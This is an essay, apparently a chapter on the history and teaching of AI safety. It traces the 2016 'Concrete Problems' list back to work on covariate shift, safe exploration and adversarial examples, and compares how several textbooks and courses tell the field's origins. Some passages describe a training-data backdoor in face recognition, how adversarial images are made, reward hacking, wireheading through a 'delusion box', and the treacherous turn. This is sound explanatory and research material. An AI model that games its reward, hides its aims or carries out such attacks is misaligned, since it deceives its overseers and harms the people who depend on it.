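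The remaining problem is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office. If it has never met a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues argue that a system should often do well in new conditions, and that it should know when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. Even a system with no chance of making good predictions could meet the second requirement by estimating that its error rate is high.

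In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, and they also found a sizable literature on distributional shift. They found less on side effects and reward hacking, and described their own suggestions for those two as preliminary. The claim that the problems have a long history in machine learning is therefore much stronger for safe exploration and distributional shift than for the other three.

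### Shifted data, from 2000

Statisticians had already worked on covariate shift, a form of distributional shift in which inputs become more or less common but the right answer for each input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues trace a method for handling it to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The method weights each training example by how common its input is in use divided by how common it was in training.

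In an invented example, a company trains a classifier to recognise spoken commands from recordings made in an office, where 95 per cent of recordings are clean and 5 per cent are noisy. It then installs the classifier in a factory, where the proportions are very different. For each recording, the classifier gives an answer and a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

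| Recording | Share in the office | Share in the factory | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Noisy | 5% | 80% | 60% | 90% |

In the office the classifier is right 96.1 per cent of the time (95 per cent of 98, plus 5 per cent of 60), and its average confidence is 97.6 per cent. An engineer who compares the two sees a gap of 1.5 points and concludes that the confidence is trustworthy. In the factory, accuracy falls to 67.6 per cent but average confidence only to 91.6, a gap of 24 points.

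The classifier was always overconfident about noisy recordings. The office test hid this because only one in twenty recordings was noisy, and for the same reason training did little to correct it. The high confidence also makes human review, the usual safeguard, ineffective. If the company has a person check every answer with a confidence below 80 per cent, that person will see none of the noisy recordings, although the classifier gets four in ten of them wrong. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a wrong medical diagnosis made so confidently that no doctor reviews it.

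Shimodaira's ratio lets the engineer see the problem without labelling any recordings from the factory. Noisy recordings are 16 times as common there as in the office, so each one in the office test gets a weight of 16. Each clean recording gets a weight of about a fifth. The reweighted office results give the correct accuracy for the factory, 67.6 per cent.

Reweighting makes the test less informative, however. If the office test had 1,000 recordings, only 50 were noisy, and those 50 now account for four-fifths of the result. By the standard formula, the reweighted test is about as informative as 78 ordinary recordings. If the office test had contained no noisy recordings, the ratio would have had no finite value and the method would have failed. The engineer also has to assume that the same sound means the same command in both places, and can't test this without labelled recordings from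 the factory. Amodei and colleagues considered this the worst feature of covariate shift for safety, because the assumption can fail without anyone noticing.

### Robots that have to get home

Safe exploration has a clear founding paper, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). In it, Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most exploration methods assumed ergodicity, which means that a system can get from any situation to any other, and so can eventually recover from every mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash.

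Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the assumption with a definition of safety. The operators choose a home position and a safety level, written δ. A way of exploring is δ-safe if, whenever the operators call the helicopter back, perhaps because fuel is running low, there is a return plan that would get it home with a probability of at least δ. With δ set at 0.99, the helicopter must always have at least a 99% chance of returning safely.

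The definition is strict because the same return plan has to work across everything the helicopter considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent with two equally likely maps of its surroundings. Both maps show a way back, but by different routes, and the agent doesn't know which map is right, so it can be certain that a way back exists and still be unsafe. They also show that a list of forbidden places is not enough to ensure safety, since the same action can be part of both a safe plan and a dangerous one.

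They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any plan meets the definition, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. So they used a stricter test that a computer can run quickly. It works with the average of the possible worlds and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose an action either always leads home or always leads into a pit, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The true probability of getting home is one half, but the penalty reduces it to zero in the stricter test. The agent never breaks the original definition, but it leaves unexplored some places that it could have visited safely.

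With this method the agent could explore simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. In experiments that included Martian terrain, it explored better than the standard methods did, which makes sense because an agent that gets stuck stops exploring. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause also used Martian terrain in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which appeared in the same month as "Concrete Problems". Their rover fails if it tries a slope steeper than 30 degrees. They pointed out that a rover that only avoids such slopes may still drive into a spot from which every way out is too steep.

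### Images that fool a network

The best-known part of this ancestry is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it. Most people had assumed that a tiny change to an image would not affect the network's answer, since the object in the image stays the same.

A network receives an image as a list of pixel values, x, each between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label, l, and searched for the smallest change, r, that kept every pixel within that range and made the network label x + r as l. The exact problem is hard, so they instead minimised the sum of the size of the change and the network's error, measured as if l were the right answer. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

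For every image they tried, on every network they studied, the researchers found a small distortion that made the network misclassify it. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 pictures was about 0.0065. On handwritten digits, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0 per cent. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 per cent. A system can therefore cope well with ordinary disturbance and fail completely against one designed to fool it.

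The same images often fooled other networks too. In the main comparison of digit classifiers, images made to fool one network caused error rates of 2 to 87 per cent in the others. Szegedy and colleagues also reduced a small network's error rate to below 1.2 per cent by mixing adversarial examples into its training. Careful use of the best standard technique gave about 1.3 per cent.

The claim to priority is open to some dispute, because Battista Biggio and colleagues also published on evading classifiers in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness, so deep learning did not create it. They also noted that nobody had yet built a network that resisted such images and kept the best available accuracy on ordinary ones.

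Amodei and colleagues connected this work to reward hacking. If a robot's reward comes from a neural network trained to judge whether a room is clean, the network may give very high scores to some scenes that no person would call clean. A robot that searches for high scores could find those scenes.

The claim that AI safety began with these papers is debatable. Shimodaira was trying to improve statistical prediction, and Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a puzzle about how networks represent images. Moldovan and Abbeel did write about safety, but mostly the safety of the machine itself. Placing all these papers at the start of a field that got its present name later resembles Newton's misreading of Galileo, as Kuhn described it. Defenders of the account can fairly reply that researchers who work on confident errors today still use these definitions and measurements,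 whatever they were first meant for. That makes the papers a source of the field's methods, but it is weaker evidence that they were the source of its purpose.

### The list five years later

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems", also co-wrote this update. The 2021 paper's survey of earlier agendas for building safe machine-learning systems begins with a 2015 paper by Russell and others on research priorities, followed by "Concrete Problems" and a 2016 agenda by Jessica Taylor and colleagues, who were then at MIRI.

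Hendrycks and colleagues sorted problems into four areas by the kind of protection researchers could add, whereas Amodei and colleagues had sorted them by where the design went wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the areas to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together let fewer hazards through.

- Robustness is the familiar problem of unusual or hostile inputs. A driverless car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt.
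- Monitoring means finding out what a system is doing and when to distrust it. It includes detecting unfamiliar inputs and correcting overconfidence of the kind in the factory example.
- Alignment here means giving a system objectives that represent human values, and getting it to pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety concerns the surroundings in which people use the system, such as insecure computer networks and badly informed decision-makers. In an earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues called it "external safety".

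The table shows where the 2016 problems ended up.

| Problem in 2016 | Place in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | "Unintended consequences", under alignment |
| Reward hacking | "Proxy gaming", under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; related ideas under monitoring and proxy gaming |
| Safe exploration | No heading; a few remarks on cautious behaviour under alignment |
| Distributional shift | Robustness, with the detection of unfamiliar inputs under monitoring |

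Safe exploration, the problem with the most developed literature in 2016, therefore lost its separate place. One likely reason is that the systems had changed. Hendrycks and colleagues were writing after GPT-3, a language model that learned from a huge body of text without moving through a physical world, and they stressed problems that such models had raised. Larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic that smaller versions could not, though nobody had specifically trained them on it. A developer may therefore release a system without knowing what it can do.

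They also included deliberate attacks, which the accident definition had excluded. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only under conditions the attacker chooses. In their example, a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building works normally except that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The attacker might plant the backdoor by posting a few doctored images online, where a company collecting training data would pick them up.

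Systemic safety is the part of the paper furthest from the 2016 list. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using machine learning to find and repair weaknesses in software, and to help political leaders forecast events during a crisis. They argue that nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War but that misunderstandings between governments nearly led to disaster. A reader could fairly object that this research uses machine learning to make other things safer, rather than making machine-learning systems themselves safe. Hendrycks and colleagues call the part on decision-making speculative.

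The revised list also brings the machine-learning account closer to its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize "long-term and long-tail risks" and warn that systems may develop unintended aims such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Bostrom had argued for much the same possibility in 2012. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as one research topic among many and suggest that researchers try to detect such aims, without first asking the reader to accept that superintelligence is coming.

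Some of the old names are still in use after the reorganisation. *Mind the Gap!*, the 2025 paper that combines the two histories, discusses negative side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight under those names, and researchers still use "distributional shift" and, within reinforcement learning, "safe exploration". Adversarial examples are also still studied, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing them.

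### Why a teacher would begin here

A teacher who starts with these papers can give the class practical work in the first week. The network that Szegedy and colleagues improved with adversarial examples had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and a student can train one like it on an ordinary laptop, look for adversarial examples, count how many succeed, try a defence and count again. Students can test solutions in the same way with the pole on its cart and the room full of vases, so they can usually tell when a solution is bad.

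The student also needs no opinion about superintelligence. Someone who expects it within five years and someone who thinks it impossible can run the same experiment on the spoken-command classifier and get the same 24-point gap. The subject then looks like the rest of a machine-learning degree, with data sets, baselines and error rates. Amodei and colleagues also expected work on present systems to help against long-term risks.

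A problem simple enough for a class can be too simple to show whether a solution will work elsewhere. Much of the research on adversarial examples has concerned tiny changes to pixels, but someone who writes malicious software only has to get it past the detector and has no reason to keep it almost identical to a harmless program. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against concentrating on any one such simplification. Amodei and colleagues had a similar worry about their own test, in which a robot must avoid the vases in a room. In case the robot had merely learned to avoid those particular vases, they wanted researchers to change the layout on every attempt and eventually to try the solution on entirely new tasks.

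The method also favours failures that present systems already show. Students can measure overconfidence because current classifiers are overconfident. The shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues described is harder to fit into such a course, because in 2015 they had no system that would resist being shut down and had to reason about a hypothetical one.

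## What current textbooks and courses say about the field's beginnings

Until recently, teachers had to assemble AI safety courses from blog posts and research papers that differed in technical depth and style, according to the AI Safety Atlas project's description on Manifund, a website where projects raise money. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is an online textbook written for the French Center for AI Safety to unify this material into "a seamless narrative". Teachers at several universities were using an early version before the book was finished.

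An instructor can put the main documents of both accounts on a reading list without saying which came first or mattered more, but a textbook writer has to decide whether to tell a history at all.

AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* is a good example of the older format. The site publishes introductory articles on existential safety, and this one lists more than a hundred introductions by other people, sorted by length and format rather than by date. It puts "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the longer introductions and *Superintelligence* among the books. It also includes Omohundro's 2008 paper on drives and three works by Yudkowsky.

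The editors' six top recommendations include neither "Concrete Problems" nor *Superintelligence*. One is a short essay by Soares. Another, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others who built much of modern deep learning, is a warning about rapid progress in AI. The editors caution that some introductions are more than five years old and that *Superintelligence* has little about modern deep learning systems. They recommend works that are useful now, which is sensible for a reading list, but it gradually removes the evidence of how the subject developed.

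Most of the courses on the list come from non-profits and student groups. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI risk, has four entries, and student groups at Stanford, Harvard and MIT have written their own syllabuses. Only two entries belong to a university alone, a 2018 Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence and a Stanford course on alignment research. Several titles use the word "alignment", but only one refers to machine learning, *Intro to ML Safety* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Titles are poor evidence of what teachers say about the past, but these suggest that the rationalists' vocabulary has spread widely.

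Stanford also covers AI safety in courses on other subjects. In *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) lectures on it to students of trust and safety, the work of protecting people from abuse on online platforms. His main headings cover how companies build safety into their models, how the most advanced models differ from models that anyone can download, and what regulators are doing. None of them is historical, so "Foundations" in the subtitle, "Foundations and Misuse", seems to mean the foundations of present practice.

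### A textbook with no founding date

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, led the 2021 revision of the concrete problems and directs the Center for AI Safety. His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025. It comes with a free course for people without technical training. Participants spend nine weeks in small discussion groups and then four weeks on their own project (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, 2024). In 2025 the course ran in spring and summer, and the winning projects listed in *Featured Projects* ranged from adversarial attacks to China's prospects of concentrating its computing power.

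Hendrycks's book contains a history of AI, but its contents and index show no similar history of AI safety. The second chapter begins with early ideas about thinking machines and Turing's test, then covers the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s that gave AI its name, an early chatbot, two periods in which enthusiasm collapsed, and the rise of deep learning. A later part of the chapter is a timeline of neural-network designs. The index has entries for Turing, Isaac Asimov, and even the nuclear physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, but none for Wiener, Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, LessWrong, or the Singularity Institute under either of its names. An index can miss a passing remark, but probably not a whole page on the field's origins.

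The book's more than 460 references do not favour either account. They include neither "Concrete Problems" nor anything by Yudkowsky, but people from both sides appear through other work. Hendrycks cites five works that Bostrom wrote or co-wrote, and other work by four of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems". He also cites Omohundro on drives, and a 2012 chapter by Anna Salamon and Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute. Two posts come from the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, and two essays are by Scott Alexander, a blogger well known in the rationalist community. The book leaves out that community's history and its founder, Yudkowsky.

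The chapter on making individual systems safe covers monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety, the four areas into which Hendrycks and his colleagues sorted the field in 2021. The 2016 list has therefore influenced the textbook indirectly. The textbook moves proxy gaming, the 2021 name for reward hacking, from alignment to robustness. This makes some sense because the book describes proxy gaming as exploiting weaknesses in whatever is judging the system, much as an attacker exploits weaknesses in an image classifier.

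The part on alignment covers much of what Bostrom and Omohundro argued about power, including the danger of a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates only until it is strong enough not to need to. Hendrycks also supports the argument with international relations theory, which the early writers did not use. Structural realists hold that states seek power mainly because no higher authority protects them, whatever their leaders want, and he applies the same reasoning to AI systems that have to look after themselves. The oldest work in that chapter's references is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hendrycks's recommended reading includes a 2024 paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, "Instrumental Divergence", whose title plays on Bostrom's "instrumental convergence".

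The book doesn't say how the field began, so a reader can only infer an origin from what it teaches first. The opening chapter sorts catastrophic risks into four groups: malicious use, races between companies or armies, failures inside organisations, and rogue AIs that escape human control. Malicious use comes first, although Amodei and colleagues had excluded it from their definition of an accident. Rogue AIs, the only one of the four that was the Singularity Institute's main worry, come last. The next chapter explains deep learning. If the course follows the book's order, its first weeks cover both catastrophe, which is central to the rationalist account, and deep learning systems, which are central to the machine-learning account. Neither account would lead a reader to expect that order, and it is weak evidence of what Hendrycks believes about the field's beginnings.

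The chapter on safety engineering, the discipline that studies how systems of all kinds cause accidents, provides stronger evidence. Hendrycks writes that we can view AI safety as "a special case of safety engineering" and applies several of the discipline's terms to AI. A failure mode is a way a system can fail, such as pursuing a simplified goal as efficiently as possible with no regard for side effects. A hazard is a source of danger, such as distributional shift. A threat is a hazard with hostile intent, such as a person who contaminates a system's training data. The first two examples correspond to problems on the 2016 list, although he explains them in the language of safety engineers.

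He then gives the standard formula for risk. The risk from a hazard is the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity, and the total risk of a system is the sum over all its hazards:

Risk = Σ P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

In an invented example, a hospital's chatbot has a one in ten chance each year of giving advice that does 100 units of harm. A system that controls a power grid has a one in ten thousand chance each year of causing a collapse that does a million units. The expected harm is 10 units a year from the chatbot and 100 from the grid system. Halving the chance of a collapse would prevent 50 units a year, five times as much as fixing the chatbot completely. Rare disasters might therefore deserve more attention than frequent mistakes, and this argument doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

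A longer version of the formula adds two factors, exposure and vulnerability. Hendrycks explains them with a slippery floor. Exposure depends on how many people walk across it and how long it stays wet, and vulnerability depends on things like the strength of their bones. The longer formula is useful for finding remedies, since reducing any factor reduces the risk. For example, people who cannot make the floor less slippery can still reduce exposure by closing the corridor. Hendrycks does not claim that the longer formula is mathematically rigorous.

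In the same chapter, Hendrycks makes his most direct disagreement with people in the field, some of whom talk of "solving the alignment problem". He thinks the phrase encourages a search for a perfect solution at the expense of measures that would reduce the danger substantially. He points out that nobody talks about solving the intelligence problem, only about improving capabilities. He proposes making catastrophic risks negligible instead, and gives as an example a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01 per cent per century. That is ambitious, at about a thousandth of the chance that Carlsmith gave for catastrophe by 2070, but like an engineering target, it is a number that people can approach by degrees.

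If this textbook has an implied history, it therefore starts with the study of industrial accidents, not with Yudkowsky or the 2016 paper. The chapter draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in some complex technologies, and on Leveson, who treats safety as a property of whole systems. Hendrycks recommends this discipline's concepts because they apply to any technology, but he does not claim that AI safety descended from it. He also warns against simply copying the safety measures of aircraft or nuclear weapons.

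### A history with three lines of descent

*Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, by contrast, is a chapter devoted to the field's history. It says that people named the problem decades before anyone had methods for working on it, and it describes three lineages that converge in the present field.

The first lineage is control and alignment. The chapter credits Wiener with the first clear statement of the control problem, in 1960. He feared that a machine would pursue a literal goal faster than people could follow, and that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn off". Good's intelligence explosion comes next. The second lineage is system-safety engineering, which the chapter represents with Leveson's 1995 book. The third is the philosophy of existential risk, from Omohundro in 2008 to Bostrom in 2014. A timeline starts all three with Turing in 1950. Amodei and colleagues then turn these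 concerns into practical problems for machine-learning researchers, which the chapter calls the "handoff to the empirical era".

A separate note on fiction lists Asimov's laws of robotics (1942), the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) and the film *Ex Machina* (2014), and matches each to a present concern, such as deceptive alignment for *Ex Machina*. According to the note, which keeps these stories apart from the research, they shaped how the public thinks about every problem in the book. That seems fair for Asimov, whom Hendrycks also discusses in a chapter on machine ethics, but it is harder to believe of *Ex Machina*, which came out in the same year as *Superintelligence*.

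This counts as a combined account, because the earlier writers raise the worry and the 2016 paper turns it into research. But it leaves out the people the two rival accounts put at the beginning. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* does not mention Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute or LessWrong, and its timeline jumps from 1995 to 2008, skipping the institute's founding and its early work on friendly machines. It also leaves out the machine-learning research on covariate shift, safe exploration and adversarial examples. A student would learn that the 2016 problems came from cybernetics (Wiener's science of control and communication), safety engineering and philosophy, but not that some of them came from machine learning.

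The omission of machine learning is harder to defend, because Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the earlier research on distributional shift and safe exploration. The chapter also gives no example of a 2016 problem that came from Leveson, although her lineage is one of the three that supposedly led to the paper. The convergence is plausible as a description of the concerns that people now group under AI safety. Showing influence would require evidence that people in one lineage had read those in another, and only the third lineage has much of that evidence, since Bostrom credited Omohundro.

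Some of the smaller claims are also doubtful. The chapter describes Leveson's insight as the root of "defense-in-depth", the use of several layers of protection in case one fails, but the practice is older than her 1995 book. The psychologist James Reason published the work behind the Swiss cheese model in 1990. Hendrycks treats that model as one of the traditional techniques that are insufficient for complex systems, and he presents Leveson's approach as an alternative to them. The chapter also places her work "long before ML", but Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple machine that learns from examples, in 1958. These mistakes all make the past look more like a series of steps towards the present than it was.

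### One sentence of philosophers and a divided literature

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* is a research paper, but newcomers could easily use its background section as an introduction. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller wrote it to show that people who study AI safety rarely work with people who study AI ethics, meaning fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller trace ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky by way of the 2016 paper.

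Roytburg and Miller add that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has strongly influenced the field's direction. They also write that AI alignment, interpretability and AI control (restricting what a possibly harmful system can do) emerged from the 2016 agenda. But work on alignment and interpretability began before then. Soares and his colleagues had presented their work on the shutdown button in 2014, and they were far from the first to work on alignment. By early 2014, Karen Simonyan and others had published a method for showing which parts of an image drive a network's answer, which Hendrycks includes in his references on transparency. The 2016 paper may have given such work a larger audience.

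The introduction to the same paper gives a different impression, saying that the safety community has historically emphasized technical guarantees around robustness, alignment and distributional shift as well as long-term existential risk. Robustness and distributional shift belong to the machine-learning account, and the research on them did not come from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Choosing philosophers as founders suits the paper's argument, because the distance between safety and ethics looks natural if safety began with worries about extinction and ethics with worries about injustice. The two communities look closer if much of safety began with engineers who studied why classifiers fail, since fairness researchers also study classifiers that fail.

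The paper's main contribution is a count of who writes with whom. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 a mixture. They then classified each author by their papers and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two.

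They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two people from the same community. The share was 73.5 per cent among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent among those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two communities counts once in the overall figure but counts against each community separately. For example, if there were 100 collaborations within safety, the percentages imply about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, so 177 of the 213 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, would be within one community.

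That arithmetic works exactly if the calculation leaves out authors with mixed records, who make up 51 per cent of the 4,564. In that case, the divide is real for people who stay on one side, but the paper's claim of a "schism" is somewhat too strong, because about half of the regular authors have published work that uses both vocabularies. The paper emphasizes that a few people and papers provide most of the connections, and 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities.

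The study's data begin in 2020, so they cannot test the paper's account of the field's origins. The study also treats safety as one community. Someone could use the same method to measure how often safety researchers who study robustness write papers with those who study existential risk. If they rarely did, that would be some reason to think that two traditions still exist under one name. A count of papers from 2010 to 2016 would be better still, because the two accounts say the field began in those years.

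### The count

The table compares five works. Burden et al. are there because they tell the rationalist account at length.

| Work | Earliest date for the field | First person credited | Singularity Institute (MIRI) or LessWrong | *Superintelligence* | "Concrete Problems" | History of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | None | None | Neither in the index | In the references | Not in the references | None |
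| AISafety.info | None | None | Both, in titles on the list | Recommended | Recommended | None |
| *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* | 1950 | Turing on the timeline, Wiener in the text | Neither | Cited | The end point | Combined |
| *Mind the Gap!* | None | Bostrom, with Yudkowsky | Neither in the background section | Bostrom cited | Turns worries into research | Combined, in two sentences |
| Burden et al. | Before 2000, as speculation | Turing, as a speculator | The institute | Opens the modern era | Absent | Rationalist |

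Of the five works, two have no history of the field, two tell the combined account and one tells the rationalist account. None tells only the machine-learning account. Two looser cases could be added. The Stanford lecture by Stamos has no historical heading, so it would be a third work without a history. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, a 2025 survey that starts with Bostrom in 2014, would be a second rationalist one, though a strict reader might call it combined because it says that rigorous research began in the mid-2010s.

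The pure machine-learning account is therefore rare in this group. The closest is the survey of earlier agendas in the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues, but it includes an agenda from MIRI, and a list of related work is not a claim about who founded a field. The account may be more common as an assumption than as a written history, because researchers who think the field began in 2016 can cite papers from 2016 onwards without mentioning how it began.

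The pure rationalist account has lasted better in print, but mostly among people who write about existential risk or the history of ideas about it. Bostrom is the writer the five works most have in common. All of them cite or recommend something by him, including the textbook that does not mention Yudkowsky. *Superintelligence* therefore still appears in introductions that leave out the history in which it is the turning point. "Concrete Problems" is missing from two of the five, a full history and a full textbook, which is surprising because so many people treat the paper as a starting point for the field.

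### How well Kuhn's prediction does

Kuhn's view of textbooks suggested that an introduction's starting date would follow the methods it teaches. *Historical Roots* fits this well. It treats everything before 2016 as background, begins the modern field with experiments, and presents all the earlier figures as contributors to problems that researchers now recognise. The chapter calls Good's speculation the "direct ancestor" of today's idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design. In 1965 Good was writing about what an ultraintelligent machine would mean for humanity, before there was any such research programme for him to contribute to, though it is easy to read him as a contributor now.

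Burden et al. fit Kuhn's account less well. They start with people who reasoned about superintelligent agents, as Kuhn would lead one to expect from a history of existential safety. But most of the current research they describe involves trained systems, and they do not date the start of that research to the 2016 paper. Their subject seems to have influenced where they start more than modern methods did.

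Hendrycks's textbook gives a history of AI instead of an account of how AI safety began. This fits Kuhn's view in one way, since the people and events in that history lead to the neural networks that the rest of the book discusses. It is the usual history of AI, told from the point of view of deep learning. But Kuhn also thought that textbooks commonly give students a version of their own field's past, and this book gives students of AI safety none.

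One explanation is that AI safety does not yet have the agreement that Kuhn thought came before textbooks. The book gives this some support. Hendrycks describes research on AI risk as new and rapidly evolving, and he draws on economics, biology, philosophy and engineering because no one discipline covers the subject. A book that takes its concepts from so many older fields has no single history to shorten. Many of the courses that AISafety.info lists also come from students and charities, with no established profession to tell them which history is standard. But a simpler explanation works equally well. The book is already more than five hundred pages long, and a practical introduction can leave out the history because readers can understand the risks without it.

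Nothing in the table clearly contradicts Kuhn's prediction, but there was little chance of finding a case that did. The sample includes no course made up entirely of machine-learning experiments, and the two combined accounts are compatible with almost any method. The table contains one good match for the prediction, one partial match and several cases to which it barely applies.

The sample is small, but the way it was selected is a worse problem. *Historical Roots* and *Mind the Gap!* are in it because they state an origin, and Burden et al. are in it because they tell the rationalist account, so they can't show how common such histories are. Only the textbook, the reading list and the Stanford lecture are included because people teach with them, and none of the three has a history of the field. That is the most informative result, but it is weak evidence that such histories are uncommon.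 Even if half of all teaching materials had one, three picked at random would all lack one an eighth of the time, and these three were not picked at random.

The comparison also leaves out BlueDot's courses, the *AI Safety Atlas*, Wikipedia's article on AI safety, and dedicated university courses, including any at Berkeley or Toronto. These probably reach more students than a research paper's background section. *Intro to ML Safety* would be an especially useful test because its title suggests that it teaches machine-learning methods, and Kuhn's prediction for such a course is definite. If its lectures open with Yudkowsky, that would count against the prediction.

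## Where the ideas in the 2016 paper came from

The combined account is right only if the problems in the 2016 paper grew out of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worries, and the machine-learning account is right only if engineers already had those problems. The evidence on this is unusually good. Amodei and colleagues listed 170 references and thanked 29 people, and Amodei gave an interview about the paper's origins ten weeks after it appeared. MIRI had also published the transcript of a long argument that two of the six authors had with Yudkowsky in 2013.

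Neither account is right about all five problems. Safe exploration and distributional shift came from machine learning and statistics. People worried about advanced AI did much to define the other three problems, but most of the proposed solutions came from machine learning.

### Whom the authors credit

Amodei and colleagues cite their sources by number, so Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's names appear only in the reference list. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three times: on the long-term implications of AI, as their example of an extreme scenario, and in a review of related efforts near the end. They cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk twice. When they complain that talk of superintelligence lacks precision, they cite critical reviews of Bostrom's book by Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence. So even where they distance themselves from Bostrom, they are taking a position in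 the debate he started.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers the earlier writers in its review of related efforts, under the heading "Futurist Community". It credits the Future of Humanity Institute with work on how future systems might learn or carry out human preferences, and cites four papers, including Armstrong's "Utility indifference". It credits MIRI with five papers, all on mathematical questions about idealised agents, and says that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning.

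The same review credits engineers who had formally verified the collision-avoidance system for American aircraft. It also credits the 1994 paper by Weld and Etzioni that Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky could have cited. In that paper, Weld and Etzioni asked researchers to formalise Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people.

About 26 of the 170 references, or 15 per cent, concern the long-term safety of AI or the control of agents far more capable than any that existed in 2016. This count measures breadth of reading better than influence. A single essay can matter more than twenty papers on statistics, so where the 26 appear is more informative.

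| Problem | Works cited in its section | Of these, on controlling advanced agents | Main ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | 12 | 4 | Both |
| Reward hacking | 26 | 9 | Both |
| Scalable oversight | 11 | 1 | Both, through Paul Christiano |
| Safe exploration | 17 | 0 | Machine learning |
| Distributional shift | 63 | 0 | Machine learning and statistics |

Deciding which works belong in the third column takes some judgement, but moving one or two would not change the pattern.

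### Problem by problem

Amodei and colleagues say that Armstrong had already discussed a version of the side effects problem informally, under the heading of "low impact agents". They cite his 2012 LessWrong post "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed", though their reference does not name the forum, and they credit no other earlier statement of the problem. Most of their suggested remedies come from elsewhere. Empowerment, for example, comes from research on agents that explore without any outside reward, where researchers usually try to increase it, not penalise it.

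"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. It cites seven works on wireheading, by Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bill Hibbard, Roman Yampolskiy and others. None is by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or the staff of MIRI. Three appeared in a journal or conference proceedings devoted to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The machine-learning account leaves out this group, who studied idealised learning agents mathematically, and the rationalist account tends to as well.

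One of the seven, a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, describes a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it perceives. A standard reinforcement learner will use the box to make its reward look high and neglect the outside world. Amodei and colleagues noted that work on the problem had been mostly theoretical, and suggested attaching a delusion box to any simulated environment to test which learning methods resist it. This is the clearest case of translation in the 2016 paper, because it turns a thought experiment about ideal agents into a proposed experiment.

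Other parts of the reward-hacking section come from more ordinary sources. Besides Goodhart's law, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses an advertising program that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still, so a brief burst of clicks can make an advertisement permanently dominant. This example comes from research on real advertising systems. The paper also mentions the evolved circuit that turned into a radio, an example that MIRI's researchers used too.

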